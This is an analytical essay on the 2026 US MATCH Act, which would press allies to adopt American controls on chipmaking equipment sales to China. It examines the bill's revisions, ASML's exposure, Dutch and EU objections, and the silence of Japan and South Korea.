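Washington does not seem to treat signing a declaration as proof that a country is reliable. Singapore signed both declarations, the second on 15 November. Four days later, BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips going there because of the risk of diversion. It also warned that countries that tolerated evasion of the new rule could face import restrictions or a lower status in the American export control system.

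## Responses to the MATCH Act in 2026

The MATCH Act would give allies a deadline to adopt American limits on chipmaking equipment, and American officials would impose the limits on countries that missed it. The bill would press the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling immersion lithography machines to most Chinese plants. Congress was considering it when Sjoerdsma signed the Pax Silica declaration for the Netherlands in June 2026. Dutch ministers had mostly avoided discussing American pressure in public since 2019, but they openly criticised this bill from May to December 2026.

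### The bill of April 2026

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican congressman from Washington state, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) on 2 April with ten co-sponsors from both parties. The bill would keep certain machines out of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba altogether. It would also deny particular Chinese plants almost any item that American rules could cover, as well as servicing.

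The countrywide ban had to include every DUV immersion machine, however old or slow. It also covered tools for cryogenic etching, cobalt deposition and the vertical wiring that connects stacked memory chips. Officials would add other equipment if no Chinese company made it in high volume to the standard of the world's leading supplier.

The ban on supplying particular plants covered any that made advanced chips and any that SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong or a Chinese toolmaker had ever owned, even if they made only simple chips for products like washing machines. Servicing included repairs, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting, so an ASML engineer in the Netherlands would have needed a licence to advise SMIC over a video call, and officials would normally have refused it. The bill exempted existing advanced plants in China that foreign companies own and run, such as Samsung's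 in Xi'an.

Allies would have had 150 days to act:

1. As soon as the bill became law, the State Department and BIS would start talks with every friendly country that makes the listed equipment.
2. Within 60 days they would send Congress a list of the machines and plants.
3. By day 150 they would either certify that all these countries had matching controls or name those that did not.
4. They would then apply American controls to equipment from the named countries. They could claim jurisdiction over the machines themselves or restrict the use of American components in them.

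Officials could extend the 150-day deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an allied government was taking "concrete, verifiable steps". The timetable was still tight. Japan brought its first controls into force almost six months after the understanding of late January 2023, and the Netherlands did so after about seven. Both would have missed the original deadline but met the extended one.

An ally that adopted matching controls late could get the American ones lifted. If it later weakened its own rules, officials would have to reimpose the American controls within 60 days of finding that it had. An ally might keep its controls only because of that threat, so keeping them would reveal little about whether it wanted them. The law would expire after five years, and whether allies kept their controls then would be more informative, unless they expected Congress to renew it.

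### How Congress softened the bill

Freifeld reported for Reuters on 16 April that Baumgartner was already offering a narrower version of the MATCH Act. The first version had alarmed companies in the United States and abroad, partly because it added new rules as well as making allies match existing American ones.

| Subject | Bill of 2 April | Substitute of mid-April |
|---|---|---|
| Countrywide bans | DUV immersion machines, cryogenic etching tools and others | DUV immersion machines still included; cryogenic etching tools removed |
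| Named chipmakers | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei and Hua Hong | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, at plants where Washington bars American tools |
| Servicing at covered plants | Licence required, with a policy of denial | Licence required, without that policy |

The changes helped Lam Research and Tokyo Electron, which make cryogenic etching tools, more than they helped ASML. The countrywide ban on immersion lithography machines remained, and it would fall on foreign firms because no American company makes them. A Dutch minister who already suspected Washington of commercial motives could have taken this as confirmation. But Chinese chipmakers use immersion machines to make advanced chips by multipatterning, so a congressman who cared only about security might also have kept that ban.

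The bill then became part of the negotiations over the annual defence bill. In August three conservative groups urged House Republican leaders to include it, along with two bills on AI chips, but Semafor reported that the White House opposed all three bills. The bills gained momentum in the autumn from the controversy over Nvidia and Megaspeed, although that concerned the smuggling of American chips, not Dutch or Japanese machines.

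On 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) cited Democratic senator Ruben Gallego, who thought the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until the next year. The text of the defence bill came out the same day and included the act. Shepardson and Freifeld quoted Chris McGuire, a former Biden White House official, as saying that negotiators had softened the original act but that it would still require a ban on the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can now buy.

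If McGuire's description is exact, the December version bases US control more on the American components in a foreign machine than on a direct claim over the whole machine. The change would make little difference to ASML if the company cannot replace those components. But it might make the measure harder for the Dutch government to attack as extraterritorial, because a country has a stronger claim to restrict parts made by its own companies than machines made by foreign ones.

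The House could vote on the defence bill that week. Allies have no deadline until both chambers pass the bill and the president signs it.

### The case for the bill and the toolmakers' replies

The sponsors make a commercial argument as well as a military one. In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, the Republican senator Pete Ricketts complained that American restrictions on chipmaking equipment are stronger than close allies' restrictions, and that this "puts American companies last". He also said that Beijing uses front companies to get around controls on named buyers, which is an argument for countrywide bans. Andy Kim, a Democrat, stressed keeping the best tools from China through diplomacy. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Lawmakers Propose Crackdown on Chip Tool Sales to China* (2026), the goal was to put companies such as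 ASML and Tokyo Electron under the same curbs as their American competitors.

The argument about front companies is good, and Allen and Goldston made it too. The commercial argument is weaker, because American toolmakers' growing revenue in China suggests that foreign competitors had not pushed them out. No American company loses sales of immersion machines to ASML, so the ban on those machines has to be justified on security grounds rather than commercial ones.

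Supporters outside Congress describe the problem in different ways. *PRIMER* (2026), a briefing from the Vandenberg Coalition, which backs the bill, says American controls do not stop allies from buying American chipmaking technology and reselling it to China. This is misleading because BIS already restricts the re-export of American tools. The larger gap is that allied companies can sell their own machines. *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, says Congress wants to lock China out of the global market for advanced chipmaking. That aim is much broader than keeping tools away from the Chinese military, and an ally could reasonably support one but not the other.

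American toolmakers have mixed interests. Freifeld reports their complaint that allied controls still leave them at a disadvantage, and manufacturers' objection that restrictions reduce their exports. The toolmakers would gain if Tokyo Electron also lost the Chinese customers they have already lost, but not if Congress restricted more of their own products.

ASML has called the bill a bad idea and argued that a blockade would speed up the development of Chinese tools, according to *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a summary by the Chinese technology site 快科技 of a report in the Taiwanese newspaper Digitimes. ASML has a financial interest in this argument, but Chinese toolmakers' recent gains give it some weight. Supporters of the bill could answer that China has been trying to replace foreign tools anyway, and that lithography tools would be the hardest to replace.

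The April text handled this risk badly because its restrictions depended on whether China could make a tool "as of the date of the enactment" of the law. On a literal reading, if a Chinese company learned to make a comparable tool two years later, allied firms would still be unable to sell theirs, and they would lose the revenue while Chinese plants bought the local product.

IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), drawing on Het Financieele Dagblad, reported that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales were at risk. This is probably near the upper limit of the possible losses, because it assumes that ASML could neither sell nor service machines in China. The bill exempted foreign-owned plants, and the April substitute no longer presumed that officials would refuse permission for servicing. But immersion machines made up most of ASML's machine sales to China in 2025, so the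 countrywide ban could still cost it billions of euros a year, even with the exemption.

### Dutch objections from May to December

Sjoerdsma told parliament on 12 May that he, the prime minister and the foreign minister had first raised their objections with American officials in person, during the Dutch royal couple's visit to the United States. His written answers, in Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma's *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (2026), are the fullest statement of the Dutch position.

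He objected to the bill's extraterritorial reach and warned that broad measures could reduce chip companies' revenue, weaken their market position and make trade less predictable. In the same answers, he said the Netherlands shares "in general terms" its partners' security concerns about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology, and has restricted exports for that reason.

Hoogeveen, a member of parliament for the right-wing party JA21, had asked whether a ban on servicing would force ASML to break its contracts. Sjoerdsma explained what the bill said about servicing but did not answer the question. He did not answer it in June either, when he was asked about the risk of legal claims. The June questions also covered a Chinese decree that lets Beijing list foreign organisations for helping to carry out another country's extraterritorial rules. Sjoerdsma (2026) declined to speculate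 about Chinese countermeasures, but the decree is an obvious danger to ASML. If BIS imposed the controls directly, the company might have to choose between an American penalty and a Chinese one. If the Dutch government adopted the same controls, ASML could at least say it was obeying Dutch law, although Beijing might then punish the Netherlands instead.

The Dutch government's tone sharpened over the summer and autumn. NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) reported that the June trip was the second by cabinet members in a short period, and that Sjoerdsma seemed mainly irritated after meeting his American counterpart. On 18 November the government told Politico that the bill's reach over ASML's Chinese sales was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). IO+'s *Dutch reject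 US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) described this as a formal rejection on grounds of sovereignty and economic risk.

The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" in Paris on 2 December. *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (Chen, 2026), a *Global Times* article, cites the remark from Reuters and presents it as evidence of a growing rift in the West. Jetten and Sjoerdsma had by then promised to do "everything in their power" to get the proposal scrapped, according to IO+, and Sjoerdsma planned to return to Washington on 9 and 10 December. Public promises like these make it politically harder to give in later.

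### Aim, method or cost

The Dutch government's objection to the American method is consistent with what it said before 2026, and ministers have repeated it throughout. The objection is probably sincere, but it does not fully explain how loudly ministers have protested. They ran no comparable public campaign in 2023, when BIS used equally extraterritorial rules to take control of exports of two older ASML machines. The MATCH Act would cost ASML much more, which probably explains some of the difference.

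Dutch officials could negotiate with BIS in private, but a bill in Congress is public from the start, so ministers who want to change legislators' minds have more reason to speak openly. The White House's reported opposition to the bill also made it safer to criticise, because a minister who did so was not necessarily disagreeing with the president.

Dutch ministers agree only partly with Washington's aim. Sjoerdsma called the Dutch approach "surgical" and said that officials judge every application on its merits. For example, Dutch officials could approve the sale of an older immersion machine to a Chinese plant that makes chips for car brakes if they investigated the plant and found no military link. Under the April bill, they would have to refuse the sale because the machine was on the countrywide list.

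The Dutch government would therefore probably have resisted this restriction even if the Americans had asked politely. The April text allowed it to write the rules itself. An ally that objected only to American officials licensing its exports could have avoided American licensing by passing a matching law. But a government may also refuse on principle to legislate under a threat.

The evidence fits a Dutch government that wants to keep advanced tools from the Chinese military, does not want to ban sales to ordinary Chinese plants, and resents being told to. It is difficult to say how much of its reluctance comes from a lower estimate of the danger and how much from concern for ASML's revenue, because a ministry would cite proportionality in either case.

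### Support from Brussels, Paris and Berlin

EU trade ministers discussed the bill on 30 November. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands, and several ministers raised the matter with the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. This account comes from *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), Xinhua's summary of a Politico report. Xinhua is China's state news agency and has an interest in showing Western disagreement, but its article also reports that the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, offered to deepen coordination with the United States through dialogue.

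Other outlets confirm the main point of his remarks. The Star's *EU backs Netherlands in fight over US curbs on ASML’s China business* (2026) quotes his demand that controls be "agreed not imposed". *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026), from the German news agency dpa-AFX, says the EU shares the American aim, which it links to common security, but that it warns the US against coercing European toolmakers.

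Šefčovič also called the EU's controls effective and said there was "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026). That is a bold claim, since the European Commission leaves licensing and enforcement to national authorities. It also does not address the main complaint of the Act's sponsors, who want to stop sales that European law allows. A legal sale of an immersion machine to a Chinese plant is not a leak in his sense.

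Germany aligned its equipment controls with the American ones in 2024, but its support for the Dutch suggests a limit to how far it will go. It also has companies to protect. Zeiss and the laser maker Trumpf supply ASML, and the April bill covered components as well as complete machines. Zeiss warned that the measures would disproportionately burden European technology companies and could disrupt supply chains.

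French industry is less obviously exposed. The trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, said only that France was worried and would see what Congress decided. President Macron went a little further when he appeared with Jetten in Paris, saying that Europe "must show solidarity when a member state is subjected to economic pressure", though he did not name the United States. France has long argued for European autonomy from Washington, so its support may reflect that position more than any view about exporting chipmaking machines to China.

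### What the EU could do in return

Sjoerdsma told parliament in June that European law offers several ways to soften the effect of other countries' extraterritorial rules, but he would not speculate about using any of them. The two obvious candidates are the blocking statute of 1996 and the anti-coercion instrument, in force since December 2023. The blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with listed foreign laws, and the EU could add the MATCH Act to the list. The anti-coercion instrument lets the EU retaliate, for example with tariffs, when another country uses trade measures to force a member state to change its policy.

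The bill closely matches the conduct the second instrument covers, because it threatens to restrict a country's exports unless its government adopts particular laws. Macron's wording in Paris also resembles the instrument's purpose, though he did not mention the instrument.

Like the British order of 1982, the blocking statute could make it illegal for ASML to obey the American rule. But ASML would still need American components, which the April text specifically allowed officials to restrict. Retaliation would put pressure on Washington instead of ASML, but it would risk a trade war over a product that only a few EU countries help to make. Belgium's or Portugal's support at a ministers' meeting does not show that either would accept American tariffs for ASML's sake.

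### Japan and South Korea

The bill would also affect Japanese companies. CSIS names Nikon and Canon among the bill's primary targets, and IO+ adds Tokyo Electron. The reports by Freifeld and IO+ quote no Japanese official on the subject, but this is weak evidence that the Japanese government has said nothing publicly. Dutch outlets tend to follow Dutch ministers, and a Japanese minister's answer at a press conference or in parliament might never appear in English. The same caution applies to South Korea.

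If the Japanese government has in fact said little in public, there are several possible explanations.

| Possible reason | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Japan wants tighter controls | It has kept widening its own controls since 2023 | It judges applications case by case and has not presumed denial |
| It fears Washington | It is funding American factories under a tariff deal and needs American support over Taiwan | The Netherlands also depends on the United States but protested |
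| It fears Beijing | China has restricted exports to dozens of Japanese organisations | Criticising the bill would please Beijing |
| It is negotiating in private | Sjoerdsma said the Dutch had discussed the bill with other countries | He did not say which |
| It has less to lose than the Dutch | The April substitute dropped cryogenic etching tools, and ASML dominates immersion lithography | Nikon also makes immersion machines, and the limits on named Chinese chipmakers cover other tools |

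Fear of China could explain why a government that liked the bill didn't endorse it, but not why a government that disliked it didn't object. Fear of the United States could explain the failure to object, but not the failure to endorse. Knowing only that Japan feared one of the two countries would therefore not show whether it liked the bill.

Japan does protest when foreign measures hurt its companies. After China imposed deposits on imports of a Japanese chipmaking chemical in September, the government's chief spokesman, Minoru Kihara, promised to "respond appropriately", as Chan and Yamaguchi reported. But the next month, the trade minister, Ryosei Akazawa, praised a US chip plant that Japan had agreed to help fund, according to Tuoi Tre News' *U.S. chip project significant for Japan-U.S. AI edge* (2026). Publicly attacking Congress would have fitted badly with that effort.

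Japan may also be letting the Dutch risk annoying Washington. If Sjoerdsma persuades Congress to narrow the bill, Tokyo Electron and Nikon could benefit without any Japanese minister having taken that risk. This seems at least as likely as Japanese enthusiasm for the bill, but Japan would also be publicly silent if it were holding private talks. A request from Tokyo to exempt particular Japanese machines, if it became public, would distinguish reluctance from support much better than more months of silence.

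South Korea would have even less reason to comment on the bill. The bill exempts Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese plants, and both companies are still waiting for their 2027 licences. BIS already controls South Korean chipmaking equipment directly, so a law requiring it to do so whenever an ally fails to act would change little for South Korea. The government's silence could therefore reflect relief at the exemption, fear for the licences, or indifference to controls that BIS already imposes.

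### The protests and the earlier silence

The Dutch campaign shows that the government will criticise the United States openly when it objects strongly enough. This makes fear of American retaliation a less convincing explanation for why it said little about the controls it adopted from 2023 to 2025. Ministers may have said little about American pressure then because they agreed with those controls or, like ASML, expected them to cost little.

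The inference is only moderately strong, because the cabinet has changed and lobbying over the bill had to be more public. It also barely applies to Japan, whose government may have kept quiet about the earlier controls for the same reasons it may be keeping quiet now.

The bill has also weakened the incentive for quiet cooperation. In December 2024, BIS granted the Netherlands and Japan an exemption because of their own controls, but under the April bill those controls would no longer have been enough. A government that expects each concession to lead to a larger demand has less reason to make the next one, even if it shares some of Washington's concerns.

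If Congress passes the act and the Netherlands adopts matching controls before the deadline, Dutch law will newly ban selling immersion machines to ordinary Chinese plants. After months of public opposition, it would be hard to interpret that ban as anything but acquiescence, even though it would make Dutch law look more cooperative than ever.
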